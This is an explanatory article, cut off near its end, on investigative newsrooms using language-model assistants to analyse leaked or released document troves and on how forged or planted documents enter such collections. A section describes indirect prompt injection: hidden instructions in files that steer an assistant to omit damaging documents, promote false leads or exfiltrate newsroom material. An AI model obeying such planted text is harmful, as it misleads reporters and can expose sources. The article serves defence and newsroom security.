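# Using language model assistants to analyse document collections that may contain planted material

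## How reporters use language models on large document collections

Investigative reporters now use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to search, sort and summarise document collections too large to read in full. Such a collection, or trove, may come from a leak, a hack, an official release or the files that parties hand over in litigation. Reporters usually work with an assistant, which is a model together with the software that feeds it documents and shows its answers. Some assistants are agents, which choose their own next steps and can use tools such as search, e-mail or a browser. Someone who wants to influence the reporters' conclusions can exploit this with a planted document, which is any item added to the trove, or changed within it, to mislead whoever analyses it.

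Newsrooms needed software to analyse large document collections well before language models existed. More than 400 reporters in 80 countries worked through the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, with the help of open-source programs for extracting and searching text (Fortune, 2016). Keyword search finds only the words a reporter thinks to type. For its 2018 Implant Files, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which had coordinated the Panama project, trained a program to recognise deaths in more than eight million records about medical devices, because many records mentioned a death only in phrases like "the patient expired". The program found more than 2,100 deaths that the original records had obscured, according to *Leveraging AI and Technology to Investigate Power*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Specialists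 had to train that program for a single task, whereas a reporter can give a language model a new task by describing it in a sentence.

The Epstein files show how large and disorganised a document collection can be. On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice published more than 3 million pages about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, along with 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. With earlier releases, the total is nearly 3.5 million pages. According to one of the public databases in beSpacific's *AI-Powered Epstein Files Research Databases and Data Explorers*, the files contain about 1.4 million separate documents. The Columbia Journalism Review complained that files were out of sequence, with names like "EFTA00008716.pdf", and that sworn depositions were next to meaningless news clippings. Two weeks after the release, about 24 journalists at the New York Times had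 reviewed about 3 percent of the material, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*.

### From raw files to a reported finding

Reporters start by getting the files into a system they can search. The Justice Department's website for the Epstein files had a search box, but Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute interviewed five newsrooms in February 2026, and editors told her the site was hard to navigate and at times nearly incomprehensible. The BBC extracted the documents into its own database and built a search system for them. Its reporters then searched for words that business contacts would rarely use, because common ones like "investment" returned too many results. The Guardian's internal platform, Giant, accepts many file formats and, according to The Guardian's *Giant* (2021), scales up to terabytes of data. The Miami Herald downloaded each document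 and uploaded it to two outside services, Google's Pinpoint, a research tool for document collections, and Everlaw, a platform that lawyers use to review evidence. In September 2026, Everlaw counted more than 50 newsrooms and journalist organisations in its donation programme, and more than 175 investigations.

The next step is to extract text, because much of a trove consists of scans, photographs and recordings that search software can't search directly. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads text from the image of a page, and speech recognition transcribes audio. Pinpoint runs whichever it needs on each upload and typically stores the result as a PDF, according to Google's *Managing collections and documents*. In an earlier Times investigation, more than 500 hours of leaked video from an election interference group yielded 5 million words of transcript. The search engine, and usually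 the model too, then works from the extracted text, while a person who opens the file sees the original page. The text and the page may differ, and someone planting material can exploit the difference.

The software then indexes the text. A keyword index records which documents contain which words. A semantic index turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with related meanings have vectors close to each other. A search converts the reporter's question into a vector too and looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Zach Seward, who leads the Times's AI work, described the method to Jordaan (2025), in *Divining data*. He wanted it, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy*, because the members of the election interference group never said outright that they planned to spread misinformation, so there was no phrase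 to search for.

Retrieval selects the few passages the model will read before it answers. It is needed because no newsroom assistant reads millions of pages afresh for every question. Pinpoint, for example, builds a timeline from at most 100 documents and extracts data into a spreadsheet from at most 1,000, according to Google's *Use generative AI to research documents in Pinpoint*. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious agent that the Times built for the Epstein releases. A language model plans the search and translates a reporter's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The queries run over the releases, the Times's own archive and a collection of Epstein-related headlines from elsewhere. The archive and headlines help show whether a finding is new, as does Diff, a method that matches duplicate pages by their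 text and appearance. The government had released some pages more than once with different redactions, so comparing two copies could reveal what was redacted in one of them.

The assistant then combines its developers' instructions, the reporter's question and the retrieved passages into a single prompt, and the model writes an answer. In the Epstein Files Engine, the answer includes citations so that a reporter can go to the page behind each claim. Cheatsheet, an older Times tool, looks like a spreadsheet. Reporters upload a dataset and choose a "recipe", a tested procedure such as quote extraction or translation, which fills a new column with the model's results (Nguyen, 2025, *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit*). The interface labels those columns as AI-generated so that reporters know to verify them.

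Planted documents affect these two designs differently. An agent that searches before it reads sees a planted document only if the search returns it. A Cheatsheet recipe processes every row, so a planted item anywhere in the dataset reaches the model. But if the tool sends each row to the model separately, a planted item probably affects only the result for its own row. A search agent uses what it has read to choose its next query, so one bad document can distort the rest of the session.

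In the last stage, people check the results. Seward told Jordaan that "you should never trust an LLM" is an axiom in his newsroom, and that reporters always go back to the original material before anything enters a story. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Times journalists must also complete training in legal standards before they get access to the tools.

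### What newsrooms have gained, and one editor's doubts

More than 100 Times journalists used the Epstein Files Engine, and it contributed to at least 20 published stories, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Their paper also counts about 4,500 questions between 9 February and mid-June. That is roughly 225 questions per story if the number of stories was close to 20, though many questions must have been follow-ups or idle checks on a name. Nguyen and colleagues write that the verification standard "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it", a line that reached a wider audience through *Hacks/Hackers Recaps AI and Investigative Journalism Forum at The New York Times* (2026). All these figures come from the team that built the tool, and they measure only use. Nobody outside the Times has measured how often the answers were right or what they left out.

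The Times has since applied the approach to confidential records from Cornell University and to about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries. In late July 2026 it added the document agents to an internal tool called News Agent. The Times says in its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, that Cheatsheet has supported dozens of investigations. Some of the gain comes from work that no newsroom could have paid staff to do, such as screening 10,000 people for a story on taxes in Puerto Rico.

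George Zornick, who edits US political enterprise reporting at the Guardian, was more wary when he spoke to the Reuters Institute. His reporters may use Giant, AI tools or the Justice Department's website. But he thinks a model can misread context or overstate someone's connection to Epstein, and in this story an overstated connection is a legal problem as well as an error. He wants AI used "just as a starting point", with reporters verifying whatever it finds. The Guardian and the Times agree on that rule but differ in how much of the searching they are willing to build around a model.

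The rule protects against some failures much better than others. If an assistant invents a quotation, a reporter who opens the cited document will catch it. If the document is a forgery, the quotation will match and the check will pass. If the assistant never mentions a document, there is no citation to open. Assistants make such omissions even without an adversary, at rates that vary considerably with the task, and an adversary can try to cause them.

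### Prompt injection

The main technique for manipulating a model through planted material is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material it is given as an instruction. Security researchers distinguish direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, which arrives inside a document, web page or e-mail. Only indirect injection matters for a document collection, because the user is the reporter and the attacker is somebody who wrote or altered a file.

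Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older weakness of websites in which a visitor types a database command into an ordinary form field, such as the box for a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the visitor's entry, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance misleads people who expect a similar fix.

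A language model receives commands and documents together as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. The developers' request for a summary, the reporter's question and a sentence on page 14 of a leaked PDF are all part of that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks the first two as instructions and the third as content. Developers can put markers around the documents and train the model to give priority to its real instructions. These measures make the model less likely to follow a planted sentence but can't rule it out. Filters that look for known phrases work less well, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and that designers should restrict what a misled system can do. He calls the model an "inherently confusable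 deputy", meaning that an outsider without its privileges can trick it into misusing them.

Prompt injection is a different problem from hallucination, in which a model makes things up. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) explains that a model misled by injected text is wrong in a direction that somebody chose. Dekens, who works with open-source intelligence, expects the typical result to be hard to notice, such as a plausible summary that buries a contradiction or leaves out one post. That seems right, because reporters have learned to look for invented citations, and that check would not catch a summary that omits one name but cites everything accurately.

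### Who plants documents, and what they want

Some people plant forged memos, or real ones with a changed figure, to deceive journalists. This practice long predates AI, but an assistant can make the forgery more effective, because its summary restates the claim in confident prose and omits the odd letterhead or wrong typeface that might have made a person suspicious. Defences against prompt injection do not help here, because the model has followed no injected instruction and has accurately summarised a false document.

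Other people who plant material want to steer the software. They write text addressed to the model, and may hide it so that a person looking at the page sees nothing unusual. They might want to push a false lead to the top of the results, or to keep a genuine and damaging document out of the answer. Expert authentication, which establishes whether a document is genuine, doesn't help in the second case, because reporters won't ask an expert about a document that never appeared in their results.

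Someone who plants material may also be more interested in the people behind a story than in the story itself. They can build a file that contacts an outside server when opened, which shows them who is reading it. They can also inject instructions intended to make an agent with access to e-mail or a browser send notes or documents out of the newsroom (exfiltration). These attacks can succeed and harm the source even if every published sentence is true.

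A planter's options depend on when they have access to the files. Before a leak, an employee, a business contact or the organisation itself may forge documents using authentic letterheads and real mailboxes, and place them in the right folder among related documents. But they have to guess whether a leak will happen, who will receive it and what the recipients will ask.

A hacker or go-between can alter documents in transit. This position is stronger in most respects because they hold the whole collection, can fit a forgery to the genuine papers around it, and often pick the journalist who gets it. However, other copies may exist, and comparing the altered documents with the originals would show the changes.

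People with no special access can also add material to a public release or to a collection that is open to contributions. The Department of Justice warned that its January production of the Epstein files might include fake images, documents or videos, because it included everything the public had sent to the FBI that the law covered. An earlier batch contained a letter in Epstein's name that the department declared fake. Newsrooms also run open collections. *We've Built a Tool to Organize Thousands of Reader Submissions* (Chiueh, 2026) describes Re-Source, which uses machine learning to search the material that any reader can send to the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

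Most of these people get one try and no feedback. Once the files leave their hands, they do not see which assistant the newsroom uses, which passages it retrieves or how the model responds. As David C notes, attackers will probably have to hone an injection before it works, and that takes repeated attempts with visible results. This gives newsrooms an advantage, though much of the published research on attacks assumes an opponent with more attempts and feedback.

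The advantage is limited. Pinpoint's users are not all well-intentioned journalists, and Re-Source is open-source, so a patient attacker can test documents on the same software before planting them. An attacker can also include many documents in one delivery, each with a differently worded instruction, or send more to an open collection later. Keeping a newsroom's models and settings private, as the Times does, makes this testing less exact but does not prevent it.

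### An example trove

Nobody knows what share of a real trove is planted, so calculations have to use an invented example. The one here has 200,000 documents, which is the most that Google's Pinpoint accepts in one collection and about a seventh of the Epstein production by document count. At Google's limit of 20,000 uploads a day, a newsroom would need ten days to load it. Of the 200,000 documents, 20 are forged or altered and 10 others carry hidden instructions.

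The 30 planted items make up 0.015 percent of the trove. Suppose a team reads a random sample of 6,000 documents, or 3 percent of the trove, the share that the Times had reviewed after two weeks. On average, the sample will include 0.6 of the 20 forgeries, and the chance that it includes none of them is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54 percent. The chance that it includes none of the 10 documents with hidden instructions is about 74 percent.

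Reporters do not pick documents at random, and a forger who wants a document to be found will include names they are sure to search for. The chance that a person reads a given forgery could therefore be far higher than 3 percent. Hidden instructions can take effect without a person opening the file. Text extraction and indexing run over all 200,000 documents, so all ten of those instructions are in the index by the end of the tenth day.

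## How false documents have been slipped into genuine collections

The forgeries in the example trove have real counterparts. Since 2015 people have mixed false material into stolen e-mails, and forged items have also turned up in an official release. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital attacks on journalists and activists, named the first practice in *Tainted Leaks* (2017). The report defines a tainted leak as the "deliberate seeding of false information within a larger set of authentically stolen data".

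### Small changes to real documents

The best-documented tainted leak used documents stolen from David Satter, an American journalist whose book *Darkness at Dawn* examined whether Russia's security service was involved in the apartment bombings of 1999. Russia banned him in 2013. On 7 October 2016 he received an e-mail that looked like a security warning from Google, the second in three days, and entered his password on the fake sign-in page it linked to. He had temporarily switched off the second login check that might have kept the intruders out. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, which presents itself as a group of pro-Russian hacker activists, posted some of his documents on its blog.

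Satter gave his originals to Citizen Lab, whose researchers compared them with what CyberBerkut had posted. Several documents showed no observable changes, but one showed many. It was a report Satter had written for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grant-maker, about an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a US government broadcaster. His original listed 14 articles that the project had produced, while CyberBerkut's version listed 24.

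Almost all of the ten extra articles were real articles from other outlets. They were mostly about corruption and private wealth among people close to Vladimir Putin, and the work of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny appeared repeatedly. The forgers falsely implied that Satter's project had paid for them. To support this claim, they removed references to Radio Liberty throughout, so that one station's programme looked like a campaign across the Russian press. They also cut a note about a translator that would have contradicted that impression, and changed the dates and totals to fit the longer list.

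One bolder addition said that an article by the journalist Elena Vinogradova about senior officials and businessmen would appear in the newspaper *Vedomosti* on 24 or 25 October, two or three days after CyberBerkut's post. Citizen Lab thought this might mean the forgers had access to surveillance of Vinogradova. But its researchers found no sign that such an article was ever published, so the forgers may have guessed wrong or made it up.

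Russian state media used the document straight away. The news agency RIA Novosti cited it as evidence of "over 20" reports meant to discredit Putin and his circle, a count that fits only the altered list. Other Russian-language outlets claimed that Satter had commissioned the work of Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. Much of the damage therefore fell on Navalny, although the hackers had stolen Satter's e-mail, and this made the forgery harder to rebut. Navalny could deny taking the money, but he had no original to show, and reporters could have expected the same denial if the document had been genuine.

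CyberBerkut posted the report as screen captures, which carried none of the original file's metadata, such as when it was created and which program last saved it. A newsroom that ran OCR on the captures would get clean text that looked like the text of any other scan. Satter could presumably see the changes at once, but the public got a line-by-line comparison only on 25 May 2017, seven months after the post. The comparison itself took less time than that, because Citizen Lab also spent part of those months tracing the same phishing operation to 218 targets in at least 39 countries.

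CyberBerkut had done something similar a year earlier with documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded. In November 2015 it posted a version of a budget with an extra row that made Navalny's foundation look like a grantee. A strategy paper had Navalny's foundation and three Russian media outlets added to its lists, and a third document appeared to show money reaching the foundation through the Russian payment service Yandex. The forgers carelessly put a dollar amount in the column for approval dates, and left "an" in front of "news sites" after making it plural. A forger using a current language model would be less likely to make the grammatical mistake.

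These changes were discovered because another site, DC Leaks, later published unaltered copies of the same files. A *Foreign Policy* article compared the two versions. Citizen Lab confirmed each of the article's findings, identified further changes, and checked both versions against originals from the foundations' IT staff. The foundations help to fund Citizen Lab, but anybody could repeat the comparison of the two public versions. Researchers have linked DC Leaks to Russia too, so the people who published the unaltered copies may have been on the same side as the forgers. John Scott-Railton, a Citizen Lab researcher, said in Just Security's *Q & A With Citizen Lab on “Tainted Leaks”* (2017) that he could easily imagine poor coordination but could not be sure. A tool that matches near-duplicate pages, like the one in the Times's Epstein engine, could find such differences automatically if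 the newsroom has both copies.

Sometimes only the owner of stolen records has another copy, and can't publish it. In September 2016 a hacking group called Fancy Bear began releasing athletes' confidential records from the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. According to DW's *WADA slams Russia over hack attack* (2016), the agency confirmed the breach, and the athletes included the gymnast Simone Biles and the tennis players Venus and Serena Williams. A later batch covered 20 athletes from 14 countries and concerned exemptions that let athletes take otherwise banned medicines for a medical condition, according to Nextgov's *WADA Questions Data in Latest Medical Records Dump* (2016).

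On 5 October, about three weeks after the first release, the agency announced that "not all data released by Fancy Bear" matched its database. SecurityWeek took this to suggest that the hackers had manipulated some records before publishing them. That is plausible, since a changed entry could make permitted treatment look like doping, but an outdated copy or a faulty export could also explain the mismatch. According to its statement, reprinted by Infobae (2021), the agency was still working out how far the problem went and asked people to report inaccuracies. It could compare every record with its own, but could hardly publish the athletes' correct medical details to prove its point. Reporters therefore knew that some of the data was wrong but had no independent way to tell which.

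### Whole forgeries, and a victim who may have planted some

Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign faced forgeries made from scratch as well as altered messages. On 3 May, two hours before Macron's final televised debate with Marine Le Pen, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted two documents about a company in Nevis and a bank account in the Cayman Islands that supposedly belonged to him. During the debate, Le Pen said she hoped nobody would discover that he had an account in the Bahamas. Journalists and researchers showed within two days that the documents were fabricated, according to the Atlantic Council's *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*.

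The same user promised more, and on the evening of Friday 5 May links to a large collection of stolen campaign files appeared on 4chan. Hackers had broken into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues. French law forbids candidates to campaign from midnight that night until the last polls close on Sunday evening, so the campaign had a few hours to respond. At 11:56 p.m. it warned in a statement that whoever released the files had mixed false documents with real ones (Lawfare, *The Macron Leaks*).

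Most of the roughly nine gigabytes was dull. One staff member's car had broken down, and another had failed to invoice a cup of coffee. The Atlantic Council study argues that the hackers altered some messages because the real ones contained nothing damaging. One altered message told a colleague to "buy c. for the boss", implying cocaine. A receipt showed that a campaign worker had supposedly ordered mephedrone, a stimulant, for delivery to the National Assembly. Henk van Ess, of the investigative group Bellingcat, and others looked for the receipt's transaction numbers in the public ledger of Bitcoin payments but didn't find them.

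One folder misled people even though researchers have not identified any forged pages in it. Its name, "Macron_201705", suggested current campaign material, but it held papers from 2002 about a SIM card maker and a Lebanese-French businessman, Ziad Takieddine. Macron was then a 25-year-old student with no connection to either. A post that cited the folder and asked whether Macron might be arming the Islamic State group drew almost 2,000 retweets. Search tools often store a file's folder name with its text, which could pass the same false association to a language model.

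Unlike the forgers in the Satter case, these forgers left metadata in place. Some spreadsheets had passed through Russian-language versions of Microsoft's software, and one user name led researchers to an employee of a Moscow company that works with the defence ministry. In the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025), the French government said that this service had used the hacking group APT28, also called Fancy Bear, to try to destabilise the 2017 elections. The Atlantic Council's study, written six years earlier, left open whether the people who hacked the campaign also released the files, since American far-right activists did much of the early promotion. It found that the leak had no significant influence on French voters.

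After the election, the campaign suggested that some of the false material was its own. Mounir Mahjoubi, its digital director, told the New York Times that his team could not guarantee complete protection from the attacks, so it had set up false accounts with false contents "as traps", to make the hackers waste time checking what was real. The article, also published by The Independent as *Emmanuel Macron's team prepared decoy for Russian hackers*, is unclear about whether the leak contained the campaign's forgeries. It reports that Mahjoubi declined to say, but also that he listed false e-mails by the campaign among the leak's contents.

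Others were sceptical. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did Emmanuel Macron outsmart Russian hackers by planting fake information?* (2017), Thomas Rid, who studies cyber conflict, wrote that there was no evidence the campaign had deceived anybody. In emptywheel's *Macron’s False Documents*, the journalist Marcy Wheeler noted that the campaign's story had grown. In an earlier interview, the campaign had seemed to describe feeding false details to phishing pages, but now it described whole accounts full of invented documents.

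The evidence for the decoys is therefore the campaign's own word, and the campaign gained from the claim whether or not it was true, because anything embarrassing in the leak might now be a decoy. If the claim was true, such files are difficult to analyse, because an odd e-mail could come from a staff member, the hackers, or the victim's own security team, who would have sent it from a real campaign address. Asking the victim may not settle the matter, since a campaign that admits to writing false e-mails has little incentive to identify the true ones.

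A forger can also copy the look of one genuine document without access to any trove. In July 2017 Rachel Maddow said on her MSNBC programme that somebody had sent it a forged National Security Agency report through its public tip site. The forgery appeared to be top secret and named a member of Donald Trump's campaign as a participant in Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Her staff concluded that the forger had worked from a genuine agency report that the news site The Intercept had published in June, because both showed marks from the same printout. The fake had spelling and spacing errors, and it named an American citizen whose name such a report would normally withhold. The programme took about a month to make its findings public. Nobody has publicly identified the sender, but Maddow suspected that they wanted a news organisation to broadcast the fake and lose credibility on the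 whole subject.

### A forgery in an official release

In December 2025 the US Justice Department published, and then disowned, a letter supposedly from Jeffrey Epstein to Larry Nassar, a former US gymnastics team doctor imprisoned for sexually abusing athletes. Officials had held the letter for six years. Its envelope was postmarked 13 August 2019, three days after Epstein died in a Manhattan jail, and addressed to a federal prison in Tucson. Nassar was no longer there, so the post office sent it to the return address, "J. Epstein, Manhattan Correctional". The jail told the FBI about the letter on 25 September. The following year the FBI's New York office asked the bureau's laboratory to compare the handwriting with samples from Epstein's cell, according to the FBI's *Request for Laboratory Examinations*.

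Reporters learned of the letter before they could read it. Sisak and Balsamo (2023), in *New details about Jeffrey Epstein's jail suicide*, drew on more than 4,000 pages that the Associated Press had obtained from the Bureau of Prisons. These included an e-mail in which the investigator who found the envelope wrote that "it appeared he mailed it out". The article therefore described an attempt by Epstein to contact Nassar. CNN also reported that Epstein appeared to have written to Nassar (CP24, 2025). The investigator's e-mail was genuine and, as far as anyone knows, honest, but it recorded an assumption based on the outside of an envelope, which both news organisations repeated.

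The Justice Department posted the letter without comment early on 23 December 2025, among about 30,000 other pages. Its writer hinted at suicide and claimed that "our president" shared a taste for young girls. Trump was president in August 2019, and the letter briefly looked like one of the strongest links yet between him and Epstein, according to Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says*. Prosecutors have not accused Trump of any crime connected to Epstein. At 1:30 p.m. the department said it was looking into the letter's validity, and at 3:27 p.m. it called the letter fake.

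*DoJ DENIES Epstein Letter To Larry Nassar Mentioning 'Our President' Is Real* (Malashenko, 2025) lists the reasons that the Justice Department attributed to the FBI for denying that the letter was real. The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's. The postmark was dated after his death and came from northern Virginia, although he had been held in New York. The return address omitted his jail and the inmate number that outgoing prison mail must carry.

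These signs differ in strength. CP24 pointed out that prison staff can read outgoing mail and so delay it, which might explain the date of the postmark, but not why a letter from a Manhattan jail entered the post in Virginia. The missing inmate number is better evidence than the return address, which did name the jail, if loosely. The remark about handwriting would be the strongest sign if a laboratory report supported it, but Malashenko searched the release and found the request for an analysis but no result. FOX 2 Detroit's *Unanswered questions as DOJ refutes letter to child predator Larry Nassar* (2025) reports that when a local television station asked how the FBI had reached its conclusion, a spokesperson referred it back to the Justice Department.

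The letter is very probably a forgery, but the department answers to the president the letter appears to accuse, and a published laboratory report would have persuaded more people than a post on X.

FOX 2 Detroit also reported that prison records documented the letter's arrival in the jail's mail room. Those records give the letter good provenance after September 2019 and show that the government received the envelope, but they can't show who wrote the letter inside. The forger could hardly have known in 2019 that Congress would order the files released six years later. They may not have intended to mislead reporters, but the release still made the letter look like an official document.

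A fake video got into the files in the same month. The clip seemed to show Epstein attempting suicide in his cell, and it fooled the celebrity news site TMZ among others, according to Mediaite's *DOJ Included Fake Epstein Suicide Video in Latest Release*. The cell door in the video did not match his. The Jerusalem Post reported that the clip had circulated online for years, that documents in the same release identified it as a fake, and that it was removed from the department's website.

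In both cases, the files contained a warning as well as the forgery. The page number on the FBI's request for a handwriting test is only nine lower than the Nassar letter's. A person leafing through the pages in order might have found the request, but an assistant that retrieves passages by their similarity to a question about Trump could easily return only the letter.

The Department of Justice's review was not designed to catch forgeries. The department said that more than 500 lawyers and reviewers worked on the much larger January release. It described their instructions for redacting pages but mentioned no effort to remove forgeries.

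### Patterns in the known cases

Whole forgeries have usually failed because some detail clashed with outside evidence, such as a payment ledger, a cell door or a postmark. A few people with the right knowledge could check these details, and the public often had an answer within hours or days. The small edits to Satter's report and the foundations' budget offered much less to check. The organisations existed and nearly all the added articles were real, so an assistant that tried to corroborate the altered versions would have found evidence that made them look more reliable. These changes were exposed by comparing the documents with the originals, which most people who receive a leak don't have.

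Genuine documents also make a forgery placed among them more credible. When WikiLeaks promoted the Macron files, about an hour after they appeared on 4chan, it argued that it was "not economically feasible to fabricate the whole". That was surely right, but it is almost no evidence that any single document is genuine. In the example trove, 20 of 200,000 documents, or one in 10,000, are forged or altered. If a reporter authenticates 100 documents at random, the chance that none has been tampered with is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 99 percent, compared with 100 percent if the trove contained no forgeries at all. A clean sample of that size can confirm that a leak is broadly real, but it is hardly any evidence about the one memo that a story depends on.

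Timing has mattered most where whoever planted the documents controlled their release. The forged bank papers appeared two hours before a debate, and the Macron files a few hours before the legal campaign blackout. On 31 July, twelve weeks after the vote, WikiLeaks published a searchable archive of 21,075 e-mails it called verified. Others could probably have verified the e-mails faster, but not within a weekend. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks* argues that a single large release exploited how little the press could verify quickly. Scott-Railton described tainted leaks to Just Security as "quick to gain traction, and time consuming to disprove". Assistants probably widen that gap, because they can bring a striking forgery to a reporter's attention within minutes of the upload, while obtaining an original or a handwriting report takes as long as before.

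Delay can sometimes work against the forger. Citizen Lab judged that the Macron campaign's midnight warning, together with the French electoral authority's request that the media not relay the files, probably made journalists more cautious. The warning was useful even though it did not identify the false documents. It could also have shielded the campaign from a genuine, damaging document, and reporters had no quick way to tell genuine documents from false ones.

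No public record shows how common planting is. The known cases came to light because someone held an original, the forger made a mistake, or a government disowned its own file. Without one of these, a planted document would look like any other. Most of the cases also involve Russia or American presidential politics, which may mean that planting is more frequent there or that more people were checking. All of them were attempts to deceive human readers. The record is even shorter for instructions hidden for software, which have since appeared in court filings. Comparing every document in one large leak with its original would give a rate for that leak, but the victim would have to open the rest of its files to outsiders, and few victims of a hack would agree to that.

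## Receiving and storing files without exposing the source

Citizen Lab could show what CyberBerkut had changed because David Satter still had his originals. A newsroom that receives a leak likewise needs a copy of the files exactly as they arrived, so that experts can examine it later. But reporters also have to open the files, which may contain malware, links that reveal who is reading, or marks that identify the source. Using an assistant adds another risk, because the model often runs on another company's computers.

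### Getting the files to an isolated machine

Many newsrooms accept leaks through SecureDrop, according to The Guardian's *When security matters*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation developed it to let sources send files anonymously. The system encrypts every submission and keeps few records of when sources and reporters were in touch. The newsroom owns the servers, so nobody can secretly subpoena an outside company for the material, according to SecureDrop.

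A reporter downloads the encrypted files to an online computer, then uses a USB stick or DVD to move them to a second computer, the Secure Viewing Station. Only this second computer has the key to decrypt the files, and it never connects to the internet or the office network, according to SecureDrop's *Set Up the Secure Viewing Station*. Reporters should copy the files onto it before decrypting them, because someone might otherwise recover the decrypted versions from the stick later, according to SecureDrop's *Using the Secure Viewing Station*.

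SecureDrop does not scan submissions for malware, so protection comes from keeping the viewing station offline. A malicious file might take over the station, but it can't send anything out. For the same reason, a tracking image in a document can't contact its owner's server. Reporters can undo this protection with a phone. According to SecureDrop's *Working with Documents*, they should never scan a QR code in a submission with a connected device, because the device may visit the link automatically. They also shouldn't photograph documents with a phone, since many phones back up pictures to a cloud service.

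This process is slow. *SecureDrop Workstation* (2021), the system developers' slides for the free-software conference LibrePlanet, estimates that a round trip between the machines takes about an hour. It also notes that an offline computer is hard to update and imperfectly isolated. The developers' alternative is a single computer running Qubes, an operating system that keeps tasks in separate virtual machines and can discard a machine after use.

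SecureDrop recommends printing documents where possible instead of copying them to an everyday computer, because paper doesn't carry malware. Printing works for a memo, but the example trove would take 500,000 pages if its documents average 2.5 pages, as in the Epstein files. A large trove therefore has to stay digital, and a newsroom that wants an assistant to read it must either move the files to a machine that can reach a model or run a model on the offline machine.

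### Sealing the original and converting a copy

Before anyone cleans or converts a file, the newsroom should compute its hash, a short value calculated from every byte of the file. With the common SHA-256 method, the value is 64 characters long, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. For the example trove, the newsroom can list all 200,000 hashes, hash the list, and leave that single value with a lawyer. If somebody later questions a document, the newsroom can show that the file has not changed since the lawyer received the value.

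The originals then go onto an encrypted drive that nobody works from, along with a record of when they arrived and who has handled them. That record doesn't cover what happened to the files before the newsroom received them. A matching hash shows that a document hasn't changed since it arrived, but it could already have been a forgery by then.

The list of hashes should stay private. An organisation that gave each employee a slightly different version of a file, and kept those versions, could hash them and look for the one that matches a published hash.

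Sealing has to come first because some routine precautions destroy originals. Metadata Cleaner, a tool that comes with the viewing station's operating system, deletes the original file when it makes a clean one. SecureDrop's developers also recommend deleting submissions regularly, in case someone breaks into the server. Both precautions are sensible only if a sealed copy exists elsewhere.

Newsrooms can make working copies with Dangerzone, a program that the journalist and programmer Micah Lee developed and the Freedom of the Press Foundation now offers. It turns each page into an image, builds a new PDF from the images, and runs OCR so reporters can search it, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026). *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that the design assumes a determined attacker will take over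 the software that opens the document. Dangerzone therefore runs that software in a container with no network access. Since version 0.7.0, an attacker would also have to break through gVisor, a barrier from Google, to reach the core of the operating system.

Because only pixels leave the container, the conversion removes malicious code, tracking images, clickable links and most hidden text. It also removes the file's metadata, which protects the source if the metadata includes, for example, the name of the employee who last saved the file.

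But metadata can also point to a forger, as it did in the Macron spreadsheets, and reporters who kept only Dangerzone copies would lose that evidence. Conversion also discards a spreadsheet's formulas and a text document's tracked changes, and it replaces the exact text with OCR output.

The newsroom therefore needs both the sealed original, for authentication, and the converted copy, for reading, searching and use with an assistant. If the index lists each working copy with the hash of its original, a reporter who finds something striking can have a specialist open the right original on the offline machine. Converting the example trove at an assumed ten seconds per document would take one computer 23 days, so a newsroom would have to spread the work over several.

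### Marks that survive conversion

Dangerzone does not remove marks from the visible page. Printers can add codes too faint to notice, and SecureDrop warns that these and other concealed data may survive printing. A forgery sent to Rachel Maddow showed that such marks can survive publication too.

An organisation can also vary the wording, giving each recipient a copy with its own combination of synonyms, commas or rounded figures. A memo with ten places where either of two words would do has 1,024 possible versions, enough to give each of 1,000 employees a different one, and nothing in any single copy looks wrong. A newsroom that publishes the whole memo identifies the leaker. Quoting part of it narrows the search, because each varied word in the quotation roughly halves the number of suspects. Five such words would leave about 31 of the 1,000.

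Assistants slightly increase the risk that a marked document will expose its source. Reporters ask them for exact quotations because those are easy to check, but an exact quotation preserves any wording that was varied to identify the recipient. A paraphrase removes varied synonyms but may keep a varied date or figure. A newsroom could find the differences by comparing copies from two recipients, but with a single copy it can't tell whether the document is marked. It can ask the source how many people received the document and whether each got it separately. If being identified would put the source in danger, the safest course is to publish neither the document nor long quotations from it.

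### What happened to two million test prompts

A reporter who uploads a document to a hosted model sends it to at least one other company, and often to several. A router may pass the request to a reseller, which passes it to the company that runs the model, and each of them can read the whole prompt. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team tested what happens to prompts along the way by seeding two million of them with traceable secrets (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

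Each prompt, sent between July and November 2026, contained its own web links and login details, such as keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each key was sent in only one request, so if anyone used it, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and which route that prompt had taken.

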